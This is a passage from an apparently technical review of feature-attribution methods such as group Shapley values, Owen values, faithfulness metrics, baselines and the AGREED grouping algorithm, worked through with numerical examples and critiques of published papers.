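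For the linear models, correlation increased the gap but between-group products did not. Correlation also increased the gap for the cosine models with no interactions or only within-group interactions. A further experiment fixed the within-group correlation at 0.87 and varied the between-group correlation. The gap stayed small as long as the between-group correlation was small.

These results fit the formula. Each between-group product involves one feature from each of two groups, so it cancels, and correlation adds terms to v, as in the example with copies. The gaps were larger with three groups than with five pairs. Jullum and colleagues suggest that more features per group add variance to the summed scores. Unequal group sizes may be another reason. A term that involves all ten features cancels for five pairs, because 2/10 = 1/5. With three groups of four, four and two features, it leaves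 a difference of 4/10 − 1/3 = 1/15 for each group of four and −2/15 for the group of two.

The cosine model with between-group interactions was an exception because it had a large gap even when all features were independent, and correlation did not increase the gap. Jullum and colleagues conclude that non-additive models often give different merged and summed scores.

The formula predicts a gap of exactly 0 here, and it is easy to check this by hand. Take the interaction h(x₁, x₅) at x₁ = a and x₅ = b. The features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average of h is 0 if neither feature is known, a if only x₁ is known and b if only x₅ is known. The terms are

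m({1}) = a, m({5}) = b, m({1, 5}) = h(a, b) − a − b

Features 1 and 5 are in different groups in both partitions. The group with feature 1 gets *a* plus half the interaction, whether the user merges features before scoring or adds their scores afterwards. The model contains seven such functions, each of two features from different groups, and by linearity their scores add up. The nonlinearity of h changes the size of the terms but not how either score divides them.

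Sampling error alone is not a convincing explanation for the jump. Jullum and colleagues estimated the averages from 1,000 random draws, and they mention that this keeps the measured gap above zero even when both conditions hold. But they scaled every model to a standard deviation of 1, so the typical error in a value of v is at most about 1/√1000, or 0.03. Errors can be larger at unusual inputs, where h grows quickly, and small errors stand out on the plots' logarithmic scale. However, the cosine model with within-group interactions uses the same h and scaling, and they report no such jump for it. There may be a mistake in the code, or the model they ran may differ from the one they printed.

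Either way, the result is not good evidence that nonlinear interactions between pairs of features make the two scores differ. The simulations also omit the most important case for independent features, an interaction among three or more features. A single product such as x₁x₂x₅ would have produced a real gap between the scores.

### Which features does a model treat as a unit?

*Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2023; published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025) starts from the same mismatch between merged and summed scores. The paper calls this a conflict of attributions and aims to use it to find which sets of features, or coalitions, form natural units for a model.

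Zheng and colleagues describe the model's output with two kinds of interaction. An AND interaction adds its value only if all its features are present. For example, a language model needs all four words of "raining cats and dogs" to interpret the phrase as heavy rain. An OR interaction adds its value if at least one of its features is present, as when either "boring" or "disappointing" makes a film review negative. The terms m are all AND interactions, so it takes several of them to describe one OR. The redundant face-or-body classifier, for instance, has a single OR interaction of 1 but three terms m. Zheng and colleagues split v into an AND part and an OR part and search for the split that leaves the fewest interactions. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its features, so the gap formula applies to both kinds.

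They then define a new value for a coalition S. Write I(T) for the AND and OR interactions of the features T added together:

extended value of S = the sum of I(T) × |S|/|T| over every T that contains all of S

Their main theorem is that the summed score of S equals this extended value plus S's share of all interactions that contain some but not all of its features. They call this share the conflict. For group A in the four-feature example, only 12x₁x₂x₃ contains both features, so the extended value is 12 × ⅔ = 8. The terms x₁, 2x₂ and half of 6x₂x₃ give a conflict of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so the summed score is 14.

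The theorem is correct, but the merged score is 12, not 8. The extended value leaves out x₁ and 2x₂, although these terms clearly belong to A. For f = x₁ + x₂, the merged and summed scores of {1, 2} are both 2, but the extended value is 0. Adding a feature that the model ignores to any coalition also reduces the coalition's extended value to 0. The extended value is therefore a poor measure of what a group contributes.

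The theorem by Zheng and colleagues also misidentifies the cause of the original mismatch. Their example uses the coalition {1, 2} and interactions among {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 4}. The mismatch comes from {1, 2, 3, 4}, because the coalition gets two quarters of that interaction when the scores of features 1 and 2 are added, but a third when the features are merged before scoring. The theorem instead attributes the mismatch to {2, 3, 4} because it contains only part of the coalition, but the coalition gets a third of that interaction either way.

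The theorem is more useful for asking whether a set of features acts as a unit. Zheng and colleagues propose three metrics for this, each between 0 and 1:

- R measures how much of one feature's Shapley value comes from interactions that contain the whole coalition.
- R′ does the same but adds up the absolute sizes of the interactions, so that positive and negative ones can't cancel.
- Q applies the same calculation as R′ to the whole coalition.

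For A in the example, Q is 8/14, or about 0.57. To test the metrics, the researchers trained neural networks to reproduce 20 functions made of known products. They then compared coalitions entirely inside the products they touched, coalitions only partly covered by the products, and mixed cases.

| Coalition | R | R′ | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| always covered completely | 0.944 | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| sometimes covered completely | 0.471 | 0.608 | 0.590 |
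| never covered completely | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.013 |

The metrics recover the known structure well. The test uses the same definition of a good coalition as the metrics, so this result mainly confirms that the networks learned the functions and that the calculation works.

For text, the researchers fine-tuned the language models BERT-large and LLaMA to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The phrase "mesmerizing performances" had a Q of about 0.74 in both models. "Rivaling blair", which cuts the film title "Blair Witch" in two, had a Q of 0.425 in BERT-large. For images, they picked ten regions of each picture by hand, including some that together formed a recognisable part. The regions of a horse's head had high values, while random sets of regions had low ones. The researchers selected these individual examples, so the results show that the metrics can match human intuition but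 not how often they do.

The last test used KataGo, a strong program for the board game Go. Zheng and colleagues had it play 40 moves against itself, then calculated the interactions among ten stones that professional players chose. Five expert players compared the resulting shape patterns with their own understanding of the game and found that only some matched. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the program has learned long-term regularities that people miss, and report that the players learned something from the patterns. That is possible, but the test could hardly have failed if both matches and mismatches count as successes.

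### Should regrouping change a score?

Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer summed scores, because they are slower to compute and are not proper Shapley values of the groups. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) supports this view by showing that, with groups as players, only the merged score satisfies all four properties that uniquely determine the Shapley value. In the example, A and B each add 3 to the baseline and 21 to the other group. Symmetry therefore requires equal scores, which permits 12 and 12 but rules out 14 and 10.

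Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, reach the opposite conclusion from different axioms. They study how to pay the owners of training data, so their players are data points instead of features. They state the dummy and symmetry properties in terms of a group's members and add a fifth axiom, that a group's score must not depend on how the other data points are grouped. Only the summed score satisfies all five.

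The merged score violates the fifth axiom in the four-feature example. If A splits into its two features while B stays whole, the merged scores become 5 and 9 for A's features and 10 for B. The total for A rises from 12 to 14 and B's score falls by 2, although neither B nor the model has changed. Lee and colleagues call this a shell company attack, because a data owner could split a dataset among subsidiaries to get more money. They prove that splitting raises the owner's expected total if the benefit of additional data levels off in a certain way.

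The company under audit may choose the partition. Splitting A would lower its total instead of raising it if the term 12x₁x₂x₃ were negative. A company could therefore try several partitions and publish the one in which a sensitive group of features looks least important. An auditor who uses merged scores should set the partition before anyone calculates them.

Summed scores have a similar weakness, however, because they depend on how the data divide information into columns. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, make this argument with examples from credit scoring. Suppose one lender counts payments less than three months late (x₁) and payments more than three months late (x₂). Another lender records the total number of late payments and the number more than three months late. The two pairs of columns contain the same information. The first lender's model is

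f = σ(−10 + x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃)

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability, and x₃ is a feature outside the late-payment group. The second lender can use σ(−10 + total + long delays + x₃), which gives every borrower the same prediction.

Suppose an extreme borrower has x₁ = 0, x₂ = 40 and x₃ = 20, and the baseline is all zeros. In the first lender's data, x₂ alone raises the probability almost to 1, and so does x₃ alone. They share the output equally, so late payments have a summed score of ½. In the second lender's data, both late-payment columns contain 40, and either one is sufficient. Three features now share the output, so late payments have a summed score of ⅔. The merged score is ½ for both lenders, because adding or removing the whole group has the same effect on the output in both cases. Chen and colleagues prove that the merged score stays the same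 under any reversible change to the columns inside a group.

In the next, more troubling example, the model is σ(−10 + 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₃), where x₁ and x₂ both describe late payments and increase the risk of default. If a borrower's values change from (2, 2, 2) to (4, 2, 2), the payment record gets worse, but the summed Shapley score for late payments falls from 1.33 to 1.16. The summed Integrated Gradients score falls from 2.00 to 1.50, while the merged score stays at 1.00. The gap formula explains the Shapley figures. The summed score exceeds the merged score by a sixth of the three-way term, which is 2 for the first set of values and 1 for the second.

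In this situation, a merged score cannot fall when a risk factor increases. The score adds values of v with the group present, which rise or stay the same, and subtracts values with the group absent, which do not change.

Chen and colleagues call groups a necessity in their title, which is true only for someone who wants these guarantees. They acknowledge that the guarantees make sense for features that describe one characteristic, such as late payments, but not for a mixture of late payments and income. Lee and colleagues' axiom is attractive when nobody disputes what counts as a single unit, as is often the case with data points. This is seldom true of table columns and pixels, which depend on someone's choice of encoding or resolution. The merged score is therefore the better choice for a group of columns that describe the same thing.

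### The Owen value

A merged score does not show how much each feature in the group contributed. A lender may want one score for late payments and also want to know which kind of delay mattered most. The Owen value, which Chen and colleagues take from a 1977 paper by the game theorist Guillermo Owen, divides each merged score among the group's features.

It averages over orders, as the Shapley value does, but uses only those in which the members of each group join one directly after another. With groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the order 2, 1, 3, 4 is allowed and 1, 3, 2, 4 is not, which leaves 8 of the 24 possible orders. A term among k groups appears when its last feature joins. Each group is equally likely to supply that feature, and so is each of the term's features within the group. Feature i in group G therefore gets

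m(u) × 1/k × 1/|u∩G|

of every term u that contains it. The term 12x₁x₂x₃ first splits into 6 for A and 6 for B. Features 1 and 2 then get 3 each, and feature 3 gets all 6 of B's share.

| Score | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 5 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 14 | 10 |
| Owen value | 4 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 12 | 12 |

The Owen values in each group add up to the merged score, so the scores for groups and for features are consistent. However, features with the same role can get different scores. The three features in x₁x₂x₃ are interchangeable, yet feature 3 gets twice as much from this term as each of the others because it is the only one from its group. As a result, the top-ranked feature changes from feature 2 under Shapley values to feature 3 under Owen values. The partition therefore affects the scores of single features too, so a user who reports Owen values needs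 to report the partition with them.

The Owen value also takes less computation, because it never combines parts of two different groups. For 50 features in five groups of ten, it requires about 82,000 values of v, while the Shapley value requires about 10^15.

Chen and colleagues compared grouping features before and after scoring them on a public credit-scoring dataset with ten features, three of which count late payments by length of delay. They took a borrower with two payments at least 90 days late, two that were 60 to 89 days late and five that were 30 to 59 days late. They moved one payment from the shortest category to the middle one, which makes the record worse. The total attribution for late payments fell when they added up Shapley values or Integrated Gradients scores, but not when they used Owen values. So the problem also occurs in a trained model with realistic inputs, although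 one borrower is too few to tell how common it is.

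## Proof and counterexample: when grouping ends the disagreement and when it does not

The methods based on v differ only in how they weight between-group interactions, so they must return the same scores if a partition leaves no such interactions. Laberge and Ahmad prove this for merged scores and extend the result to faithfulness metrics.

### The agreement proof

In symbols, a groupwise additive model has the form

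f(z) = c + g₁(z) + g₂(z) + … + g_D(z)

Here c is a constant, D is the number of groups and gᵢ depends only on the features in group i. Laberge and Ahmad need this formula to hold only in a region of the input space. For the methods based on v, the region must contain the input x, the baseline b and every mixture that takes some groups from x and the rest from b.

Adding group i to such a mixture changes only gᵢ, which goes from gᵢ(b) to gᵢ(x). The output therefore changes by

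gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(b)

whichever other groups are present. ArchAttribute measures this change with no other group present, and Occlusion measures it with all of them present. The Shapley and Banzhaf values average it over many sets of other groups. The change is the same every time, so all four scores equal gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(b). With marginal draws, the average of gᵢ over the draws replaces gᵢ(b), and the rest of the argument is the same.

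LIME also returns this score, regardless of how it weights its masks, because a linear model now fits the outputs exactly. RISE returns it after the change of scale described earlier.

For Integrated Gradients, the formula must hold on a larger region that also contains the straight line from b to x. Take f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁(1 − x₁)x₂, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The last term is 0 whenever x₁ is 0 or 1, so every method based on v gives each feature a score of 1. The term is not 0 halfway along the line, and Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 5/6 and x₂ a score of 7/6. If the formula holds on the larger region, the Integrated Gradients scores of the features in group i add up to gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(b).

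The four-feature example, f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₄ + 6x₂x₃ + 12x₁x₂x₃, becomes groupwise additive when features 1, 2 and 3 form one group and feature 4 forms the other:

| Partition | Pure effects | Shapley values | Full effects | Gap between pure and full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 3, 3 | 12, 12 | 21, 21 | 18 |
| {1, 4} and {2, 3} | 4, 8 | 10, 14 | 16, 20 | 12 |
| {1, 2, 3} and {4} | 21, 3 | 21, 3 | 21, 3 | 0 |

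The first two partitions have groups of the same size, but the second leaves a smaller gap because it keeps the product 6x₂x₃ inside a group. Group size alone therefore does not determine how much the methods disagree. The only other way to form two pairs, {1, 3} and {2, 4}, again leaves a gap of 18.

In the smallest groups that remove all between-group interactions, two features belong together if they share an interaction term or if a chain of such pairs connects them. These groups can be large. For x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄, all four features must go into one group, although x₁ and x₄ never appear in the same product. In a deep network, small interactions could easily connect all the pixels of a photograph into one group.

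Most trained models are therefore unlikely to be exactly additive, but the weights also give a bound on the disagreement for models that come close. Every weight lies between 0 and 1, so two rules' scores for a group can differ by at most the sum of the absolute values of the between-group interactions that involve it.

### Why faithfulness metrics disagree

A user who can't choose between two methods may turn to a faithfulness metric. Most of these metrics replace some features with baseline values and compare the change in output with the change that the scores predict. A catalogue of evaluation metrics by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, places several of the most influential ones in this family.

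Attribution scores satisfy sensitivity-n if, for every set of n groups, the groups' scores add up to the drop in output when the set is removed. When n = 1, this condition applies to each group separately. When n is the total number of groups, it is the same as completeness.

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced a more general metric called infidelity:

infidelity = the average of (I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² over random changes I

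In the infidelity formula, I is a list of changes to the features and φ is the list of scores per unit of change. The product I·φ is the change in output that the scores predict, and the rest of the formula is the actual change. SHAP and Occlusion scores cover the whole distance from the baseline to the input, so for them I becomes a list of zeros and ones that marks which groups to remove. *Captum* (2020), which describes a software library for attribution, presents infidelity as a generalisation of sensitivity-n.

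Laberge and Ahmad test sensitivity-1, infidelity and a metric abbreviated SWF, and treat all three as differently weighted errors of this kind. Other metrics use correlation. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) replaces random sets of features with baseline values and correlates the resulting outputs with the average score of the replaced features. A method whose scores are all double what they should be can do perfectly on this test, but not on infidelity.

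Groups A = {1, 2} and B = {3, 4} of the example show how interactions make the metrics conflict. Removing either group lowers the output by 21, and removing both lowers it by 24. The mean squared errors are:

| Test | Pure effects (3, 3) | Shapley values (12, 12) | Full effects (21, 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one group (sensitivity-1) | 324 | 81 | 0 |
| Remove both groups (completeness) | 324 | 0 | 324 |
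| Remove A, B or both, equally often (infidelity) | 324 | 54 | 108 |
| Add one group to the baseline | 0 | 81 | 324 |

Each method does best on at least one test. Occlusion has no error when the test removes one group, because that removal defines its scores. ArchAttribute likewise has no error on the last test, because that test performs the operation that defines its scores.

None of the three methods minimises the infidelity in this table. Scores of 15 and 15 would have an error of only 36. In general, if the test removes both groups with probability q and otherwise removes one of them at random, the best equal scores are

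(21 + 27q) / (1 + 3q)

This is 21, the full effect, when q is 0, and 12, the Shapley value, when q is 1. Sarpong and Commey give the general result that, for any fixed distribution of changes, the best scores solve a generalised least-squares problem. The paper that introduced infidelity presents this as a strength, because many existing methods are optimal for different choices of I. But it also means that the choice of changes largely determines which method is judged best.

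The result also depends on how many features the test replaces and which scores it checks. In the correlation study, faithfulness rose with the number of replaced features until the set was large enough to contain all the informative ones. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) distinguishes metrics that check whether features with high scores matter from metrics that check whether features with low scores don't. In the ungrouped example, the pure effects pass the first check because x₁, x₂ and x₄ all change the output, but they fail the second because removing x₃, which has a pure effect of 0, lowers the output by 18. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares metrics on tabular classification and concludes that having so many choices leaves users unsure how to proceed.

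### One explanation that is optimal on every metric

If the model is groupwise additive, removing any set of groups changes the output by the sum of gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(b) over the removed groups. The scores of these groups add up to the same number, so the error is 0 for every set. Any weighted average of these errors is also 0, regardless of how often a metric tests each set. Laberge and Ahmad conclude that all their unfaithfulness metrics reach 0 together for every method they cover.

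For example, with the groups {1, 2, 3} and {4}, the scores 21 and 3 predict losses of 21, 3 and 24, which match the actual losses exactly. A correlation metric applied to sums of scores reaches 1 if the losses vary between sets.

The argument depends on four conditions:

- The model is groupwise additive at every input that the methods and the metric create.
- The metric removes whole groups. Removing only x₃ lowers the output by 18, and the score of 21 for its group does not predict this.
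- The metric and the methods use the same baseline.
- If the baseline is a distribution, the metric uses the average output over the draws. Individual draws vary around this average, so comparing the scores with each draw separately leaves an error.

These conditions exclude one common form of infidelity, in which I is random noise instead of a removal. Suppose f = x₁² + x₂, which is additive, and x₁ = 1. Lowering x₁ by 1 reduces the output by 1, but lowering it by ½ reduces the output by ¾, so no single score per unit of change predicts both. Infidelity with noise therefore depends on the model's local shape as well as its interactions, and grouping features does not remove the curvature.

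The theorem guarantees one explanation that is optimal on every metric, but a metric may have other optima. Any two scores that add up to 24, including 0 and 24, satisfy completeness. Only metrics that test enough different sets, such as sensitivity-1, have 21 and 3 as their unique optimum.

The theorem also does not cover metrics that measure something other than prediction error. Max-sensitivity, which the 2019 infidelity paper also introduced, measures how far the scores can move when the input changes slightly. If g₁ is very steep, a tiny change to the input can change a group's score a lot, even with no interactions. Sarpong and Commey mention averaging the scores over nearby inputs as a partial remedy. This lowers max-sensitivity and, under certain conditions, does not worsen infidelity.

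### Agreement without additivity

Groupwise additivity implies agreement, but agreement does not imply groupwise additivity, because interactions can cancel. Consider three groups of one feature each, with all features 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline:

f = 5(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + 6(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) − 12x₁x₂x₃

Each feature has a pure effect of 5. Its full effect is 5 + 6 + 6 − 12 = 5, so ArchAttribute and Occlusion agree. The Shapley value is 5 + 3 + 3 − 4 = 7. A user who ran only the first two methods might conclude that the model has no interactions, but could catch the mistake with a completeness check, because each method's scores add up to 15 while the output rises by 21.

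Running more methods doesn't always help. Take

f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 6(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ − x₄)

with the same kind of input and baseline. The product expands into four pairwise interactions, two of +6 and two of −6, and each feature takes part in one of each sign. Whatever weight a method gives to pairs, the two cancel. Every feature scores 1 by every rule in the table of weights, and Integrated Gradients also gives 1, because the product stays flat along the straight line. The scores add up to 4, which is the correct total.

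Yet the scores predict the model's behavior poorly. They imply that removing features 3 and 4 together will lower the output from 4 to 2, but it rises to 8. Infidelity would detect this discrepancy if it were computed over pairs of features, but the error would be 0 under both Sensitivity-1 and completeness.

Grouping can even create disagreement here where there was none before. If features 1 and 2 form a group, their interaction of +6 moves inside it and no longer cancels their negative interactions with features 3 and 4. The group then has a pure effect of 8 and a full effect of −4.

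Averaging over many inputs makes such cancellation much harder. *GRANITE* proves that, for independent features and marginal draws, the average squared gap between full and pure effects, summed over the features, equals the difference between two measures of variance. In terms of interactions, this is

total gap = the sum over interactions of (number of features involved) × (variance of the interaction)

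Variances cannot be negative, so the terms in the total cannot cancel. If the total is 0, the model has no interactions, except possibly on a set of inputs with zero probability.

The same calculation works for independent groups, with the number of groups in place of the number of features. Suppose the features in the last example are independent and standard normal. Each of the four interactions has a variance of 36 and involves two features, so the total is 4 × 2 × 36 = 288. Merging features 1 and 2 lowers it to 3 × 2 × 36 = 216, although it raises the squared gap from 0 to 144 at the input (1, 1, 1, 1). A merge never raises the number of groups that an interaction involves, so it never raises the average gap under these conditions. Laberge and Ahmad require this property of the quantity they minimise when they search for a partition.

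An algorithm that only minimises disagreement can succeed simply by putting all the features into one group. Every method then assigns this group v(N) − v(∅), which is 24 in the four-feature example, and every metric in the theorem has an error of 0. The user learns only that the output differs from the baseline output.

Smaller groups can have a milder version of the same problem. A user who asks how much each feature in {1, 2, 3} contributed to the group's score of 21 will get the same conflicting answers as before the grouping. Laberge and Ahmad also ask in their slides how to interpret the contribution of a group. Agreement between methods is useful only if the groups are small enough, or familiar enough, for users to answer their questions from the group scores.

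### Changing the baseline

Even with a perfect partition, the scores depend on the choice of baseline. In the regrouped example, changing the baseline from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 1, 0) gives features 2 and 3 the same values in the baseline as in the input, and the baseline output becomes 2 + 6 = 8. The score of {1, 2, 3} then falls from 21 to 21 − 8 = 13 for every method, while the score of {4} stays at 3.

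The model is groupwise additive everywhere, so the methods agree whenever they use the same baseline. But two analysts with different baselines still report different numbers, and running more methods will only make each analyst more confident. Both numbers are correct, since the first is relative to a case in which all three features are absent and the second to a case in which only feature 1 is absent.

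Faithfulness metrics can't resolve this disagreement, because each analyst's scores have an error of 0 when the metric uses that analyst's baseline. With the other baseline, the score of 21 predicts a loss of 21 where the actual loss is 13, a squared error of 64. A benchmark therefore favours methods that share its baseline. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* warns that the baseline significantly affects a metric's output, and the correlation study reports results for two baselines, zero and the training average.

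Fumagalli and colleagues prove when the choice between a fixed baseline, marginal draws and conditional draws makes no difference. For a linear model, marginal draws give the same result as a fixed baseline at the average input. If the features are independent, conditional and marginal draws give the same result. If the model is also multilinear (linear in each feature when the others are held constant), both match the fixed baseline at the average input. The four-feature example is multilinear.

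Groupwise additivity alone does not guarantee that attributions agree. If g₁ = x₁² and x₁ is standard normal, the average input is 0 but the average of g₁ is 1. A fixed baseline at the average input therefore gives a score of x₁², while marginal draws give x₁² − 1.

### Correlated groups

Correlation can produce disagreement when nothing in the model interacts. Let f = x_A + x_B, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. If only x_A is known, the conditional average of x_B is ρx_A, and vice versa. With conditional draws, the values of v are

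- v(∅) = 0
- v(A) = (1 + ρ)x_A
- v(B) = (1 + ρ)x_B
- v(N) = x_A + x_B

The pure effect of A is (1 + ρ)x_A, because x_A also carries information about x_B. The full effect is v(N) − v(B) = x_A − ρx_B, because x_B already carries some of the information in x_A. At the input (1, 1) with ρ = 0.9, ArchAttribute with conditional draws would give A a score of 1.9 and Occlusion would give it 0.1. With marginal draws, both scores would be 1.

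The formula for the weights still holds, but it applies to v instead of f, and v has an interaction of −ρ(x_A + x_B) between the groups even though f has none. With conditional draws, the attributions therefore agree only if v is additive, which is guaranteed when f is additive across groups and the groups are independent. Jullum and colleagues need the same two conditions for merged and summed scores to be equal.

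A simulation by Fumagalli and colleagues shows that the effect can make an unused feature look almost as important as a used one. They drew four standard normal features with the same correlation between every pair and fitted a correctly specified model to the target 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, which does not use x₄. At the input (1, 1, 1, 1) with a correlation of 0.9, the conditional pure effects were about equally high for all four features. An exact calculation gives 6.5 for x₁ and 6.4 for x₄. The full effects were small because the three remaining features made up for the one removed.

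*GRANITE* contains a general theorem about the difference. A conditional average is a marginal average in which each draw has a weight. If S is the set of known features and z is a possible set of values for the others, the weight is

w(z) = p(z given x_S) / p(z)

For independent features, w is always 1. The difference between the conditional and marginal versions of v is therefore

δ(S) = the marginal average of (w(z) − 1) × f(x_S, z)

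The theorem is that, for the pure, Shapley and full effects, the conditional score minus the marginal score equals the score that the same rule gives when applied to δ. It holds because all three rules are linear, and it also applies to groups. In the two-feature example, δ(A) = ρx_A, δ(B) = ρx_B, and δ is 0 for the empty and complete sets. The pure effect of A in δ is therefore ρx_A and the full effect is −ρx_B. These are the amounts by which A's conditional scores differ from its marginal score, x_A.

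The theorem separates this cause of disagreement from interactions, which cause disagreement through the choice of rule. It requires the ratio w to exist, and w does not exist if one feature is an exact copy of another. For scores based on variance or prediction error, the formula for δ has extra terms because these quantities are not linear in the model.

One illustration in *GRANITE* needs a correction. Its model is 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, where x₃ is 1 or −1 with equal probability and x₄ is normally distributed around x₃. The paper gives the same conditional score for the pure and full effects of x₄, which is 2x₄ plus the average of x₃ given x₄. This is correct for the pure effect, but removing x₄ replaces 2x₄ with its conditional average, 2x₃, so the full effect should be 2x₄ − 2x₃. The example therefore contains more disagreement than the paper reports, because correlation also makes the pure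 and full effects of x₄ differ, even though x₄ doesn't interact with any other feature.

### Two kinds of cooperation

Interactions and correlation can also cancel each other. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, study this for global importance, where v(S) is the share of the target's variance that the features in S can explain. They call the difference between what two groups explain together and what they explain separately the cooperative impact:

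Ψ = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B)

König and colleagues prove that the interaction between the groups in the game defined by v is 0 if the groups are independent and the best possible predictor is groupwise additive.

The converse fails here as well. Suppose Y = X₁ + X₂ + cX₁X₂, where both features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. With c = 0 and no correlation, each feature explains half the variance of Y and both together explain all of it. With c = √6 and a correlation of 0.5, the shares are the same. Therefore, no method that uses only these shares can distinguish a model without cooperation from one with strong interactions and strong correlation.

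König and colleagues separate the two by fitting a second model. They find the groupwise additive function g_A + g_B that best approximates the full predictor and call the remainder h the pure interaction. On average, h is 0 given either group alone, so it explains nothing until both groups are known. This leads to the decomposition

Ψ = Var(h) − cross-predictability − 2 Cov(g_A, g_B)

The variance of h is the contribution of interactions. Cross-predictability measures how much of each group's additive effect the other group can predict, and it always lowers Ψ. The covariance can raise or lower Ψ. In the example with c = √6, interactions contribute 0.26 of the variance of Y, and the cross-predictability of 0.07 and the covariance term of 0.19 together cancel this contribution exactly.

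Correlation can therefore make features look as if they are redundant or interact. In one of the paper's examples, a student's exam score is 4 points for doing homework plus 2 points for attending a review session. Half the students do each, but those who did the homework tend to skip the review. Students at the review gain 2 points from it but are less likely to have done the homework, so on average they score no better than the others. Homework alone explains 2.25 of the variance, the review alone explains 0, and both together explain 3. The review has a pure effect of 0 and a full effect of 0.75, although the score is a simple sum.

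König and colleagues found both kinds of cooperation in real data. They used the leave-one-covariate-out score, a full effect that measures how much explained variance is lost when a model is refitted without one feature. In data on 6,496 wines, residual sugar had one of the highest scores for predicting quality, mainly because of its correlation with density. Sugar increases density, but the two have opposite effects on quality, and these effects cancel unless both features are known. Citric acidity was one of the best predictors by itself but had a score near 0, because volatile acidity contains much of the same information. In the California housing data, the high scores of longitude and latitude came mostly from interactions.

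Longitude and latitude belong in one group because it takes both to identify a location. Grouping sugar with density would also help someone who uses conditional draws, but with marginal draws, correlated features don't need to be grouped if the model has no interaction between them.

Median income shows how much the choice matters. König and colleagues found that income was a useful predictor of house prices alone but added little to the other features. Fumagalli and colleagues, using marginal draws, found almost the opposite, with a pure effect near 0 and a strong full effect. The two studies used different models and importance measures, so their results are not directly comparable, but this reversal would be expected if income both interacts with location and shares information with it. König and colleagues wanted to learn about house prices, while Fumagalli and colleagues wanted to know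 how a trained model uses its inputs, which is a different question even with the same features.

### Sampling error

The proofs assume exact values, but most users estimate Shapley, LIME and RISE scores from random samples, which introduces error. Grouping can remove much of this error. In a groupwise additive model, a group makes the same contribution whatever order the groups are added in, so a single random order gives its exact Shapley value. LIME also gives exact coefficients once there are enough different masks to determine them, as long as the fit includes no penalty that shrinks them.

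RISE is different because its average depends on how often the other groups are visible. Suppose the groups are {1, 2, 3} and {4}, and 100 random masks show group {4} half the time. Group {4}'s rescaled score has a true value of 3 but a standard error of about 2.1, all of it due to group {1, 2, 3}. With 10,000 masks, the standard error falls to about 0.21. RISE can therefore appear to disagree with the other methods only because it used too few masks.

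A baseline distribution adds a further source of error. If the user estimates all values of v from the same draws, the methods still agree exactly in a groupwise additive model, though they share any error in the baseline average. With fresh draws for each value, the measured gap between two methods will usually stay above 0 even if the true gap is 0, much as it did in the groupShapley simulations.

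Averages over conditional draws are harder to estimate, and their errors are systematic as well as random. *GRANITE* sorts the data into bins with similar values of the known features and averages the model's output within each bin. Narrow bins give noisy averages because they contain few points, while wide bins ignore part of the correlation. A single bin with all the data gives the marginal average. For f = x_A + x_B with ρ = 0.9, widening the bins moves the estimated pure effect of A at the input (1, 1) from 1.9 towards 1. An analyst could therefore find that conditional and marginal scores agree only because the bins were too wide.

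## Experiments on tabular models: merging the features that interact

The agreement theorem describes a good partition but doesn't give a way to find one. Trying every partition is impossible for most tables, because there are about 10.5 billion ways to partition 16 features. Laberge and Ahmad therefore propose a greedy algorithm called AGREED (Adaptive Grouping to REduce Explanation Disagreements), which merges two groups at a time and never separates them again. AGREED outputs a partition that the user can use with SHAP, LIME or any other attribution method, and it leaves the model unchanged.

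### How AGREED chooses what to merge

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Put every feature in a group of its own.
2. For each group, calculate the average squared gap between its full effect and its pure effect.
3. Take the group with the largest gap.
4. Estimate how strongly this group interacts with each of the others, and merge it with the strongest partner.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the total gap falls below a threshold or a set number of groups remains.

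The total gap is the loss that AGREED tries to reduce:

loss = the sum over all groups G of the average of (full effect of G − pure effect of G)²

For tabular data, the average usually runs over the rows of the dataset, and absent features take their values from the same dataset. This gives one partition of the features for the whole table.

The four-feature example, f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₄ + 6x₂x₃ + 12x₁x₂x₃, shows the steps for a single input of ones and a baseline of zeros. The gaps are 12, 18, 18 and 0, so the loss is 144 + 324 + 324 = 792. Features 2 and 3 tie for the largest gap, so suppose the algorithm takes feature 2. Adding features 2 and 3 together to the baseline raises the output by 8, which is 6 more than they add separately. Pairing feature 2 with feature 1 or feature 4 adds nothing extra. AGREED therefore merges 2 and 3, which lowers the loss to 144 + 144 = 288. It then merges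 feature 1 into this group, which lowers the loss to 0 and leaves feature 4 by itself.

Step 4 can go wrong if the algorithm measures interactions against only one baseline. If the model were 12x₁x₂x₃, every feature would have a gap of 12, but adding any two features to a baseline of zeros would change nothing, so no pair would seem to interact. In a table, the other features take values from many rows, and few of these rows make the product zero. Averaging over the rows solves the problem as long as the algorithm squares the interactions first, since positive and negative ones could otherwise cancel.

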